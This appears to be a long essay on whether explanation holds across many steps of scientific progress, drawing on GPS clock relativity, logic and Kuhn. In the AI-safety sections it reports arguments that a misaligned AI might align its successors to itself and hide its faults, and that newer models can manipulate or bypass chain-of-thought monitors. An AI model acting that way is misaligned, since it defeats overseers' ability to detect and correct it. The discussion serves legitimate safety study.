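# Whether Step-by-Step Explainability Holds Over Long Chains of Technological Progress

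## What is being asked, and what counts as an explanation

Most advances in science and technology come in steps that people who held the earlier ideas can learn. Physicists trained in Newton's mechanics learned Einstein's relativity, and engineers later built relativity into satellite navigation. It is less clear whether explanation still works across many such steps. Suppose that at every step people can explain their latest advance to those who understood the one before it. Can the people at the end explain what they know to someone who is still at the beginning? And if machines make the later advances, can any human follow the explanation?

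A stage is a state of knowledge or technology, together with the people or machines that hold it. A step is the move from one stage to the next, and a chain is a series of stages, numbered 0 to n, with steps between them. The assumption is that the holders of each stage can explain it to the holders of the stage just before. The question is whether the holders of stage n can explain stage n to the holders of stage 0 or, where machines hold stage n, to any human. Whether a yes follows from the assumption depends on who is listening and what the listener must be able to do afterwards, neither of which is specified in the question.

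### A clock that gains 38 microseconds a day

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver multiplies a signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. With four satellites, it has enough equations to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the satellites' clocks have to be very accurate.

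Clocks on GPS satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground for two reasons. The satellites move at about 3.9 kilometres a second, and under special relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and motion, a moving clock runs slow by a fraction v²/2c², where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. They also orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and under general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, a higher clock runs fast by a fraction ΔΦ/c², where ΔΦ is the difference in gravitational potential, the energy needed to lift one kilogram from the ground to that height. According to Richard Pogge of Ohio State University, the clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day from motion and gain about 45 from height, a net gain of about 38. He writes that without a correction, position errors would grow by about 10 kilometres each day. Before launch, engineers therefore set the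 clocks to tick slightly slow.

Suppose the person at stage 0 is Isaac Newton in 1687, the year of the *Principia*, and stage n is the 38-microsecond correction. What would Newton need before we could say he understood the correction?

### Four things people call grasping

Newton could take Pogge's word for the number, but philosophers distinguish this from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes belief as assent to a proposition and reports Alison Hills's argument that assent falls short of understanding even when the proposition contains the word "because". Someone can accept on testimony that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. Newton could likewise repeat that the clock gains time because of relativity without understanding how relativity has that effect.

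Using the correction takes an ability, though perhaps a modest one. De Jong and De Haro, in *Technological Understanding* (2026), define understanding a technology as the ability to recognise how an artefact can serve a practical aim. Newton would quickly recognise how a navigator could find longitude at sea by reading two numbers off a screen and marking them on a chart, which seventeenth-century merchants badly wanted a way to do. De Jong and De Haro ask more of designers, who must put knowledge of physical phenomena to use in a device. Newton could do some of this by following a bare rule to tune the clock down by 4.46 parts in ten billion, but he couldn't use that rule to work out the correction for a different orbit.

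Following each line of the explanation is a separate matter, and Newton would do better at it than one might expect. A light clock ticks each time a pulse of light crosses between two mirrors. If the clock flies past an observer on the ground, that observer sees the pulse take a longer, slanted path. If light has the same speed for that observer as for someone riding with the clock, each crossing takes longer for the ground observer. When the clock's speed v is far below the speed of light c, Pythagoras's theorem shows that the clock runs slow by a fraction very close to v²/2c².

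The gravitational part starts with a rocket in empty space that accelerates at a rate g, with one clock in the nose and another a distance h behind it in the tail. A signal from the nose takes about h/c to reach the tail. In that time the tail gains a speed of gh/c towards the signal, so the nose clock's ticks arrive closer together by a fraction gh/c². Einstein's equivalence principle says that a small closed room standing on the Earth behaves like such a rocket, so a clock near the ceiling must run faster than one near the floor by the same fraction. Adding up gh/c² over the climb to orbit, with g weakening on the way, gives ΔΦ/c². Newton could follow this mathematics and, if he granted the premises, agree to every line.

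Checking means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not one knows why. For example, before the first GPS satellite went up in 1977, the engineers knew that its clock would need some relativistic offset but were unsure of its size and even its sign. They built in a device that could shift the clock's frequency across the whole range of possibilities, switched the clock on in orbit, and measured its rate for three weeks. It ran fast by 4.425 parts in ten billion, or about 38.2 microseconds a day, within one per cent of the prediction. Someone who thought relativity was nonsense could have made the same measurement and got the same number, but would have had to trust the atomic clock, whose physics has its own chain of explanation.

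The most demanding sense is surveying, which means holding the main reasons for a result in mind together, beyond agreeing to each line. De Jong and De Haro build on the work of Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science who offers a usable test. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Here, the test could be to predict what happens to the clock in a lower orbit. Someone who surveys the correction will reason that a lower satellite's clock loses more time because it moves faster, and gains less because it is not as high up. At some height the two effects must cancel, and below that the clock should run slow. The effects do cancel about 3,000 kilometres above the ground, and clocks on the space shuttle, which flew far below that, lost time. Someone who has only followed the lines would have to redo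 the calculation to predict this.

Asking the listener "do you see it now?" can't replace a test of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, De Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when their understanding is far from right.

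In most cases, a person can have one of these abilities without another. A pilot uses the correction without having followed any of its derivation, and the 1977 team could check it while its theory was still in doubt. Anyone answering the question about chains therefore has to say which ability they mean.

### What Newton already believed

Newton would come to the lesson with his own view of time. In the *Scholium* from the *Principia*, he wrote that absolute time "flows equably without relation to anything external", and that hours, days and years are only "sensible measures" of it. He held that motions can speed up or slow down but the flow of time cannot, and he allowed that perhaps no motion in nature is regular enough to measure time accurately.

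Newton had thought this view through, and *Newton's Absolute Time* (Kochiras, 2016) traces how he came to it. Astronomers had known since antiquity that solar days are unequal. Better clocks then turned out to have faults too, and thinkers such as Pierre Gassendi and Isaac Barrow had already concluded that time must be independent of every clock. The belief grew out of the discovery that clocks disagree, so if a visitor told Newton about another clock that disagreed with the rest, he would have good reason to count it as further support.

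Newton knew, as a fact about pendulums, that a clock's rate could change with its place on the Earth, and he had an explanation for it. In Book III of the *Principia*, he discusses the astronomer Jean Richer, who took a pendulum clock to Cayenne, near the equator, in 1672 and found that it lost 2 minutes 28 seconds a day. Newton judged that tropical heat lengthening the pendulum could account for only a small part of the difference, and he attributed the rest to weaker gravity.

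The explanation fails for satellites. Weaker gravity makes a pendulum clock lose time, but the clock in high orbit gains time. On a tower as tall as a GPS orbit, a pendulum would swing at about a quarter of its normal rate, and inside an orbiting satellite, where everything falls together, it would not swing at all. Newton could work all this out himself. He would then know that his ready explanation was wrong, but he would still not have the right one.

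Newton would have to learn some things before he could follow the lines above. He would have to grant two premises, the constancy of the speed of light and the equivalence principle, which Ashby's *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (2003) lists among the things GPS depends on. Newton's own mechanics gives him good grounds to reject the first. A ball thrown across the deck of a moving ship shares the ship's motion, and by the same reasoning a light pulse between moving mirrors should too. The pulse would then cover its longer path at a higher speed, and the moving clock would keep perfect time. To give this up, Newton would need some of the nineteenth century's work on electricity, magnetism and light. After that he would have to accept that the time between two events depends on who measures it. The rocket argument has to wait until he does, because someone who still believes in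 absolute time will attribute the bunched-up ticks to something that happens to the signals on their way, rather than to the clocks.

### Inferential distance

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between a speaker and a listener. The term comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that a clear argument starts from what the audience already accepts and builds from there. When an explanation fails, the explainer has usually gone back one step when the listener needed two or more. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument, knowing how much simplicity has contributed to theories since Newton, but to most other people it sounds like a mildly interesting remark.

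Yudkowsky traces the habit to life in small hunter-gatherer bands, where everyone shared the same background. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was but never had to explain what an oasis is. The essay offers no data for this evolutionary claim, but its observation about failed explanations does not depend on it.

Counting steps also narrows a dispute about whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that telling does not transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge, and Linda Zagzebski held that each person has to do the grasping first-hand. Stephen Grimm replies with an everyday example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: you ask why I am late, I say "traffic", and you understand. This requires the listener to have the right "conceptual scaffolding". "Traffic" works because the listener is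 one step away, but saying "gravitational potential" to Newton would not work because he was more than one step away from that concept.

If each stage is only a step or two from the one before, people at neighbouring stages can understand one another. But the distances add up, and stage n may be hundreds of steps from stage 0. Even that count can understate the difficulty of explaining stage n to someone at stage 0, because it weighs a belief the listener must give up the same as a fact the listener lacks.

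### Three listeners, three answers

Whether the last stage can be explained then depends on what the listener may do in the meantime. A fixed listener stays at stage 0 and must have stage n explained in the terms available there. An example is Newton in 1687, spending an afternoon with a visitor from the future. He could learn to use the correction, check it with borrowed instruments, and follow its derivation as reasoning from premises he thinks false, but he could not survey the derivation. Whether a fixed listener can grasp stage n therefore depends on the sense of "grasp", and if it means surveying, he can do so only over short chains.

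A moving listener learns each stage before hearing about the next, so the inferential distance is never more than about one step. Physics students, for example, start with Newton's laws and can work out the 38 microseconds before they finish a degree, and there is no reason to think Newton would have been slower. Step-by-step explainability holds for a moving listener, in surveying too, as long as the lessons fit into a working life and the student remembers the early ones while learning the late ones. The satellite clock easily meets both conditions because a student can cover the three centuries of progress from Newton to GPS in a few years, and this limits what the example can prove.

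The collective listener is a community whose members each understand a part and rely on one another for the rest. A navigation system needs some people who know atomic clocks, others who compute orbits and others who write receiver software. Together they can keep it running even if none of them understands the whole. Such a community can achieve a lot, but its members take most of what they believe on someone else's word, and errors can persist where one person's knowledge meets another's. One manufacturer of GPS receivers applied a relativistic correction twice. In the system's early days, the official clock offset left out a small contribution from the Earth's rotation, and it took eight years after the omission was discovered to change the specification.

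These distinctions matter for supervising AI systems whose work builds on earlier work by AI, because a human supervisor who has not kept up with each stage is a fixed listener. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI had become much better at predicting DNA and protein data, but that the patterns it found were often hard for people to understand and gave no biological insight. Biologists can use such a result, and perhaps check it in the laboratory, without surveying it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that people who cannot understand what an AI system is doing will not notice its bad behaviour, and so cannot penalise it in training. That claim is too strong where people can check work without understanding it, as they can with a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to dismiss for something like a business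 strategy, which nobody can verify line by line. Some proposals for supervision, such as iterated amplification, try to close this gap in understanding by keeping every step small, but they require that people at the first stage can still come to understand the last.

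## When a step-by-step relation holds over a whole chain

The case for answering yes has the form of a mathematical induction. An induction shows that something holds of the first item in a series and that it passes from each item to the next, and concludes that it holds of them all. Applied to a chain of progress, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans grasp stage 0.
2. For every stage k, humans who grasp stage k can come to grasp stage k + 1.
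3. So humans can grasp stage n, however large n is.

The reasoning is valid. If the conclusion is false, either premise 2 is false or a word changes meaning partway through the argument.

The word most likely to change meaning is "humans". Premise 1 is about the people who live at stage 0, and it is true by definition. Premise 2 is about a listener who changes from stage to stage. The premises don't support the conclusion for a fixed listener, though it is easy to read it that way. If the listener is a group, premise 2 requires only that some members learn each new stage. The conclusion is then only that some members will understand stage n and the rest will trust their account of it.

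Premise 2 is also stronger than the assumption behind the original question, which concerned only the holders of neighbouring stages. If AI systems hold stages 50 and 51, and the later system can explain its advance to the earlier one, that assumption is satisfied without any human involvement. Premise 2 requires that a person who has been taught stage 50 can follow an explanation of stage 51 as well as the system that worked out stage 50 can.

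For a fixed listener, the argument would need "can explain to" to be transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Newton's afternoon with the visitor suggests that explaining, at least in the sense that ends in surveying, is not transitive either.

### The induction in AI safety

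AI safety researchers have used the same induction mostly to ask whether each AI system in a series is aligned, rather than whether people understand it. "Aligned" here means roughly that the system tries to do what people want.

An early version comes from a 2017 Facebook exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed iterated amplification. Yudkowsky expected that any learned system above a certain size would be hostile inside, whatever its makers trained it to do. Christiano largely agreed, if people confront an arbitrarily large system without preparation. But he replied that before anyone builds an aligned AI "with IQ 200", they can build one with an IQ of 199, and that the goal is to maintain alignment as an "inductive invariant". Programmers use this term for a property that is true when a program starts and that every step preserves, so it is still true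 whenever the program stops. Under this plan, the smartest aligned system would never be far behind the one in training.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would object to both premises. In this imagined reply, Yudkowsky would grant that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but say that any learning method strong enough to produce even a weak aligned system might already be strong enough to grow hidden goals, which would leave no stage 0 to start from. He would add that climbing through a long series of imitators is slow, so somebody else would skip the series and build the strongest system directly. Christiano answered that the first system would be below human level and similar to those of 2017, so anyone who thought it couldn't be aligned should already be able to identify the problem. As evidence of feasibility, he cited AlphaGo Zero,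 a Go program trained as a sequence of increasingly strong players that learned to imitate one another. This precedent offers limited support, because winning games shows whether a Go player has improved, and nobody has a comparable test for alignment. Christiano did not regard premise 2 as settled either. One of his worst worries was that there might be no way to make a system more capable while preserving its alignment.

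In late 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also an AI safety researcher, revived the argument in a long comment disagreeing with it. Garriga-Alonso argued that if AI N is aligned, it can help people align AI N+1. For most of its training, N+1 will be less capable than N, which leaves time to give it good values early. Garriga-Alonso compared this to induction and cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as evidence that the base case holds. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which Garriga-Alonso published under the blog name agarriga, makes the same case and adds that it isn't hard to get the next model into a state of alignment that training then tends to reinforce.

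Hubinger called this the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance of working. He objected to premise 2, arguing that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between N and N+1 keeps widening. Another commenter replied that this depends on the units, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and that models' scores in head-to-head comparisons had been rising roughly in a straight line. Hubinger responded that overseeing a system smarter than oneself may not break into smaller pieces the way other tasks do. Neither curve measures how hard it is for AI N to oversee AI N+1, so neither settles the matter.

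His other, more serious objection is that a misaligned system can be dangerous even if it can't seize power. If people use it to design its successor, it can align the successor to itself and leave seizing power to later generations. Misalignment would then be the inductive invariant. Because an induction carries forward whatever it starts with, a great deal depends on whether anyone can tell an aligned stage 0 from one that merely behaves well. Hubinger argues in his essay that the misaligned models found so far were easy cases, because they wrote down their bad reasons where people could read them.

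Even if every premise held, the induction would preserve alignment but not necessarily human understanding. Hubinger's essay uses the phrase "one-shotting alignment" for a training process that people have good reason to trust although they can't always follow what it is doing or reliably test the result. *Situational Awareness* describes a similar two-part plan in which people align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, and those systems then do the research needed to align much smarter ones. Aschenbrenner compares the first part to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. He expects AI assistants to help human overseers check large amounts of work, for instance by picking out a suspicious line among a million lines of code. He is less hopeful about overseeing a model that invents quantum physics when the overseer knows only Newtonian physics.

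*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, also favors proceeding iteratively. It calls for building safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for one generation of more capable AI after another while keeping people involved. But it reports that a central tool for this is getting weaker. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Newer models mix that reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. A method that made one step safe may therefore work less well at the next, so a run of successful steps is only limited evidence for premise 2.

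### Small differences that do not stay small

A general claim can look true at every step and still be false. The oldest example is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If some number of grains does not make a heap, adding one more won't make it a heap. It would follow by induction that a million grains do not make a heap.

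Philosophers call a word tolerant if a tiny change never affects whether it applies. "Heap" seems tolerant, and so does "can follow in an afternoon". Suppose Newton can follow an explanation with three unfamiliar steps in an afternoon. It is hard to believe that he could follow some larger number of steps but not one more. But if there is no such limit, he can also follow five hundred steps in an afternoon, which is implausible.

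Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps, but that we cannot discover where it is. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line. Some step crosses the line wherever it is drawn, so the general premise is false, even though no particular step makes it false. This disagreement makes no difference for explanation, because both groups reject the general premise and neither expects anyone to be able to identify the step at which understanding ran out.

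This is a problem for anyone who relies on a listener's reports. In a version known as the forced march, a competent speaker has to judge each case in the series in turn. Each case is so like the last that the speaker has no reason to change the answer, and so ends up saying that a million grains are not a heap. A listener who has to say after every step whether they still follow is in a similar position. This is another reason to prefer a test like De Regt's to the listener's own word.

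The heap argument ends in a contradiction, but small differences can also add up without one. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He proposed preparing 401 cups, numbered here from 0 to 400, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. In Luce's account, the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups because the difference is too small to notice, but still prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference of this kind therefore isn't transitive. With an illustrative threshold of a quarter of a cube, below which the drinker notices no difference, cup 0 tastes the same as cup 20, and cup 20 the same as cup 40, but cup 0 tastes different from cup 40.

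Whether people really taste, see and hear this way is less certain than Luce's example suggests. People's judgements about two nearly identical things vary from one trial to the next, so an experimenter has to infer matches from many answers, and matches defined by the usual statistical methods can come out transitive. Luce later moved towards that view. But the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on how perception works. Let δ be the greatest distance between stages across which an explanation succeeds. If each of n steps is no longer than δ, we can conclude only that the distance from stage 0 to stage n is at most n times δ. That doesn't show that an explanation would succeed for a fixed listener, but a moving listener only ever has to cover the latest step.

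### Which kinds of trust survive copying

*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) examines a chain in which the relation between neighbours is exact enough for proofs. One machine-learning system counts as a copy of another if it uses a different learning algorithm on the same training data, or the same algorithm on different data. Given a description of a case, each system assigns a probability to every possible answer. One example is a program that estimates whether a patient's hepatitis is absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme. The paper addresses when doctors who trust the original program may also trust a copy.

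The paper defines four answers:

- A copy is justifiably trustworthy if it gives every possible answer the same probability as the original does.
- It is equally trustworthy if it does so for the answers that matter, say moderate, major and extreme.
- It is weakly trustworthy if it gives those answers at least as much probability as the original and treats the same set of answers as possible. A program like this may raise false alarms but will not play down a serious case.
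- It is almost trustworthy if it meets the condition on probabilities but may rule some answers in or out.

All four relations are transitive, because "equal to" and "at least as great as" are transitive for numbers. However, a chain guarantees only the behaviour that every link preserves, so the guarantee can shrink as copies are added. For example, if the first copy preserves the original's behaviour on moderate, major and extreme cases, but the second preserves the first's only on major and extreme ones, the chain guarantees nothing about moderate cases.

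So trust of these kinds passes down a chain of any length, but it may not guarantee much by the end. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two systems can start out identical, each produce an endless line of copies that are weakly trustworthy with respect to their predecessors, and never agree with each other again. In their construction, each copy moves probability from an answer that doesn't matter to one that does, shifting half of what is left in one line and a third in the other. As a made-up example, suppose both originals give a patient a 40 per cent chance of serious hepatitis. After one copy the two lines give 70 and 60 per cent, and after five they give about 98 and 92. No copy understates the risk relative to its predecessor, yet both lines end up classing a patient who is probably fine as almost certainly ill.

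Unlike the relation in Luce's coffee example, "at least as great as" allows error in only one direction. The chain never understates the risk, but nothing limits how far it overstates it. If the relation were "within five percentage points of the original", even the guarantee against understatement would fail after a few copies. Only exact sameness keeps the end of a chain where it began, and a relation that strict leaves no room for progress. A teacher or an AI overseer therefore needs to know exactly what is guaranteed at each stage, and whether that guarantee would still be useful after a very long chain.

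### Errors multiply

So far, every step has been assumed to work as intended. But real lessons sometimes leave the student with a wrong idea, and later lessons build on it. Suppose a chain has 200 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure makes the whole chain fail. The chance that the chain succeeds is then p^200, which is about 13 per cent if p is 99 per cent and about 82 per cent if p is 99.9 per cent. For the chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, p would have to be about 99.995 per cent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the failure rate of a step in the history of science.

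If a reviewer catches and repairs nine out of ten failures, a step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time instead, and the chain will go from probably failing to probably working. But the reviewer has to make different mistakes from the teacher, because a student who learned the same wrong idea from the same book will find nothing to correct.

Cutting each step into smaller ones makes a chain more reliable only if the risk of error shrinks faster than the step does. Suppose we split a step that fails 1 per cent of the time into ten equal pieces. If each piece fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the ten together still fail about 1 per cent of the time, so each piece must fail less often than that for the split to help. This can happen, for example, when a long step overloads someone's memory and a short one doesn't. But if every handover carries a fixed risk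 of misunderstanding, smaller steps make the chain less reliable because they add handovers.

In a chain of AI systems that each align the next, the assumption that steps fail independently is harder to defend. A student who has misunderstood stage 12 doesn't want to spread the mistake and may notice it when a later exercise comes out wrong, but Hubinger's misaligned system would have a reason to hide its fault and pass it on. One misaligned system could then make every later failure more likely, and the later systems could not be relied on as reviewers. Such a chain might be short, though, and its length matters as well as the quality of each handover. At 98 per cent per step, ten generations all succeed about 82 per cent of the time, and fifty about 36 per cent. These percentages are invented, but researchers have begun to measure chains of AI overseers directly, which will eventually provide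 real ones.

### Time runs out, unless teaching gets cheaper

A moving listener also needs time to learn each step. If a chain has 500 steps and each takes 40 hours to learn, the whole chain takes 20,000 hours, or about ten working years at 2,000 hours a year. That is long but feasible. A chain of 2,500 steps would take fifty years, so the student would be at about retirement age on reaching the frontier.

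The frontier also moves while the student learns. At 40 hours a step, a full-time student covers 50 steps a year. If the field adds 25 new steps each year, a student who starts 500 behind gains only 25 a year and needs 20 years to catch up. If it adds 50 or more, the student never catches up. Premise 2 can still be true at every stage, because the student can always learn the next step. The induction shows that every stage can be reached eventually, but it doesn't limit how long that takes, and people have limited time.

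This calculation assumes that an old step takes as long to teach as it did when it was new. Often it takes less time, because teachers learn from later work which parts of the earlier work mattered and how to explain them more simply. Suppose that the newest step always takes 40 hours to learn, and that each new step halves the time needed to learn every older one. The total, counting back from the newest step, is 40 + 20 + 10 + ... hours, which stays below 80 however many steps there are. Someone starting from nothing could therefore reach stage 500, or stage 5,000, within two working weeks.

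No field improves its teaching that fast, but a much weaker effect also changes the answer. If each new step cuts the teaching time of every older step by just 1 per cent, the total never passes 4,000 hours. A chain of 500 steps then takes about 3,970 hours, or two working years instead of ten, and making it longer adds very little. This limit depends on the reductions continuing forever. If teaching time instead halves only until a step takes an hour, 500 steps take about 573 hours, and every further step adds another hour.

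How much teaching can be shortened in practice is an empirical question, and mathematics has the longest record to study. Shortening it also creates a problem for premise 2 as stated. A student who takes a two-year course to stage 500 does not understand stages 1 to 499 the way people at those stages did. The course may reduce whole stages to a remark or omit them, and the student could be lost in a conversation with someone from stage 200. The shortened course serves a student who wants to understand stage n, but understanding stage n does not then imply understanding every stage before it.

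### Checking can compose exactly

The induction works almost perfectly in one setting where the goal is to check a chain rather than survey it. In 2008 the computer scientist Paul Valiant introduced incrementally verifiable computation, which he motivated with a calculation so long that it outlasts the people running it. Each generation computes for as long as it lives and then hands its intermediate result to the next. The next generation needs a reason to believe that result, but if it repeated all the earlier work, it would never get any further. Valiant proposed handing over a short proof along with the result. The next generation can check this proof quickly and then replace it with a new short proof that covers its own work as well.

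Cryptographers already knew how to make a short proof that a long calculation had followed its rules, but the person making the proof needed a record of the entire calculation. Valiant avoided this by nesting the proofs. If s is the state of the computation after t steps and s′ is its state one step later, the new proof establishes that its maker had a valid proof for s and that a single permitted step leads from s to s′. Checking the old proof is itself a short calculation, so the new claim is no longer than the old one, and the new proof can be just as short. By checking one proof, the heirs are assured of every step since the beginning.

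Here too, the length of the chain causes a problem. To show that nobody can cheat, Valiant has to show that one could recover the inner proof from the outer one, and the work of recovery multiplies with every layer. A million layers would make the argument worthless. He merges the proofs for neighbouring stretches in pairs, then merges the merged proofs, and so on, so that a million steps need only about 20 layers.

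False proofs exist, but the heirs are protected because finding one would take an impractical amount of computing, provided certain assumptions in cryptography hold. The chain can be as long as any computation someone could actually carry out. Within these limits, errors don't accumulate as they did in the 200-step example, because the cheat can't feasibly produce a passing proof if any step is incorrect.

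The last generation gets a proof that someone followed the rules. The proof doesn't explain what the calculation was for, why it took the route it did, or what the answer means, so they may understand none of this. The method also works only where a machine can decide whether a step is permitted, as in arithmetic and formal proofs. It can't check a step such as "this successor is aligned", because nobody has written down the rule for doing so.

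### Theories that vouch for their successors

Mathematical logic offers another exact case in which each stage gives good grounds for the next, yet something is missing at the end. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If you believe the axioms of such a theory, T₀, you should also believe that they don't lead to a contradiction. T₀ can't prove this, so you add it as a new axiom and get a stronger theory, T₁. The same reasoning takes you from T₁ to T₂, and so on. Each extension is acceptable to anyone who accepts the theory before it.

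The process can continue past the finite stages. Combining all of them gives a theory labeled with the first infinite ordinal, ω, and the next is labeled ω + 1. Ordinals number the positions in a sequence that may continue past infinity, and their defining feature is that counting down from any of them ends after finitely many moves.

Alan Turing studied these progressions in his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939. He proved that if every whole number passes some test that a computer can carry out, then some theory at stage ω + 1 proves that they all pass. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that, with a stronger rule for extending theories, one can reach every truth of arithmetic in this way. It seems, then, that someone who took only small, justified steps would eventually learn every truth about the whole numbers.

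The difficulty lies in the word "some". An infinite stage needs a name that a formal theory can work with, and that name is a computer program that lists the stages before it. Different programs can name the same ordinal but produce different theories, which Turing exploited. His method can be illustrated with the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, assuming it is true. A program tests the even numbers one by one and lists the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on as long as they pass. If it finds an exception, it instead lists the stage that comes just after the end of its own list.

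Since the claim is true, the program never finds an exception, so it is an eccentric name for ω. Let T be the theory that combines the stages on its list. The next theory adds the axiom that T is consistent, which is enough to prove the claim. If there were an exception, the list would contain the stage after its own end, so T would include the statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom, so there is no exception.

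Every line of this proof is correct, but it gives us no new reason to believe the claim. We were entitled to the new axiom only if the program names ω, and it does so only if no even number is an exception. Someone who doesn't already know the claim is true can't tell this path from one that leads to nonsense. Turing saw this problem and wrote that his completeness theorem was of no value for settling questions of this sort. A similar worry applies to any assurance that a series of small steps leads from here to stage n. Such a series may well exist, but finding it could be as hard as the problem it was meant to solve.

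In the 1960s Feferman and, independently, Kurt Schütte removed the reasoner's freedom to choose the path. They considered a cautious mathematician who accepts the whole numbers and will define new sets only in terms of sets already defined. This mathematician may move to the stage labelled by an ordinal only after proving, at a stage already reached, that the label is a genuine ordinal. Turing's trick now fails, because the mathematician would have to prove the claim about even numbers before using it. Feferman and Schütte showed that the mathematician can reach every stage below an ordinal usually written Γ₀ (Gamma-0), which is far beyond ω, but cannot reach Γ₀ itself. A logician working from outside can prove that Γ₀ is a genuine ordinal and that all the stages below it are acceptable, but no proof available at any of those stages establishes this.

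Γ₀ does not limit human progress, because scientific and technological chains have finitely many steps and the cautious mathematician can accept any finite number. The result is relevant because it shows that being able to accept each new stage when it comes is different from having grounds now for accepting all of them, a distinction missing from the induction. Premise 2 is a claim about every stage, so whoever asserts it needs grounds for accepting all the stages in advance. A government needs the same kind of grounds when it decides whether to let a series of AI systems design their own successors without further review.

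In *Predicativity beyond Gamma-0* (2005), the mathematician Nik Weaver rejects the standard account, arguing that it assumes the cautious mathematician understands enough to take each step but not enough to see the general principle behind the steps. To move up a stage, the mathematician has to see why a proof that a label is a genuine ordinal makes it safe to reason at the stage with that label. If they can see this as a general principle, they can apply it to the whole progression at once and go past Γ₀. If they can't, Weaver sees no reason to allow them the individual moves that are supposed to reach Γ₀. He also develops his own method, which he considers acceptable to such a mathematician and which reaches ordinals well beyond Γ₀. Most logicians still treat Γ₀ as the limit, but Weaver's challenge also applies to anyone who trusts each step in a chain of explanations or of AI overseers.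 They must either have a general reason for that trust, which they should be able to state and defend before the chain begins, or examine each step when they come to it.

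## Whether physicists could explain each revolution to their predecessors

Physics is a good test of the assumption that people can explain each new stage to those at the stage before, because during its largest upheavals the leading physicists of the older stage wrote down what they thought of the new one. It is also a hard test, because the philosopher Thomas Kuhn used some of the same episodes to argue that the two sides of a scientific revolution never fully make contact with each other's views.

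### Theories without a common measure

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called the theories on either side of a revolution incommensurable, meaning that they share no neutral vocabulary for stating both and no neutral standard for judging them. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

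According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to the idea of incommensurability as a graduate student in the 1940s, while struggling with passages of Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of position. Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change.

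A simpler example comes from astronomy. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, counted the sun, but not the Earth, as a planet. Copernicus did the reverse. If a Copernican says that the planets orbit the sun, a follower of Ptolemy will take "the planets" to include the sun, and so will understand the claim to mean that the sun orbits itself.

Kuhn also argued that a revolution changes which questions a theory has to answer. Philosophers now call it Kuhn loss when a new theory drops questions that the old one answered. In René Descartes's physics, for example, a whirlpool of tiny particles carries the planets around the sun, which explains why they all travel in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws would also allow a planet to orbit in the opposite direction, so a Cartesian could rightly have complained that Newton had made this part of astronomy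 worse. Newton attributed the arrangement to God, and physicists had no better answer until Kant and Laplace suggested, later in the eighteenth century, that the planets had formed from a single rotating cloud.

Paul Feyerabend, who introduced the term "incommensurability" into the debate in the same year as Kuhn, drew a more radical conclusion. He held that "the ball fell down" means one thing to an Aristotelian, for whom the ball moves towards its natural place, and another to a Newtonian, for whom gravity pulls it towards the Earth's centre of mass. On this view, a prediction from one theory can neither agree with nor contradict a prediction from the other, even when the words are identical. Feyerabend still thought testing was possible, and he accepted that one person could use both sets of concepts at different times, as long as they did not mix them in a single argument.

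### How much of the gap remains

Kuhn narrowed his claim about incommensurability over decades. He repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can be compared, and in his later work he confined the problem to small groups of terms that people have to learn together, such as "planet" and "star", or "force" and "mass". Two theories conflict when they sort the same objects into kinds that partly overlap, with neither kind containing the other. Most terms in both theories keep their meanings.

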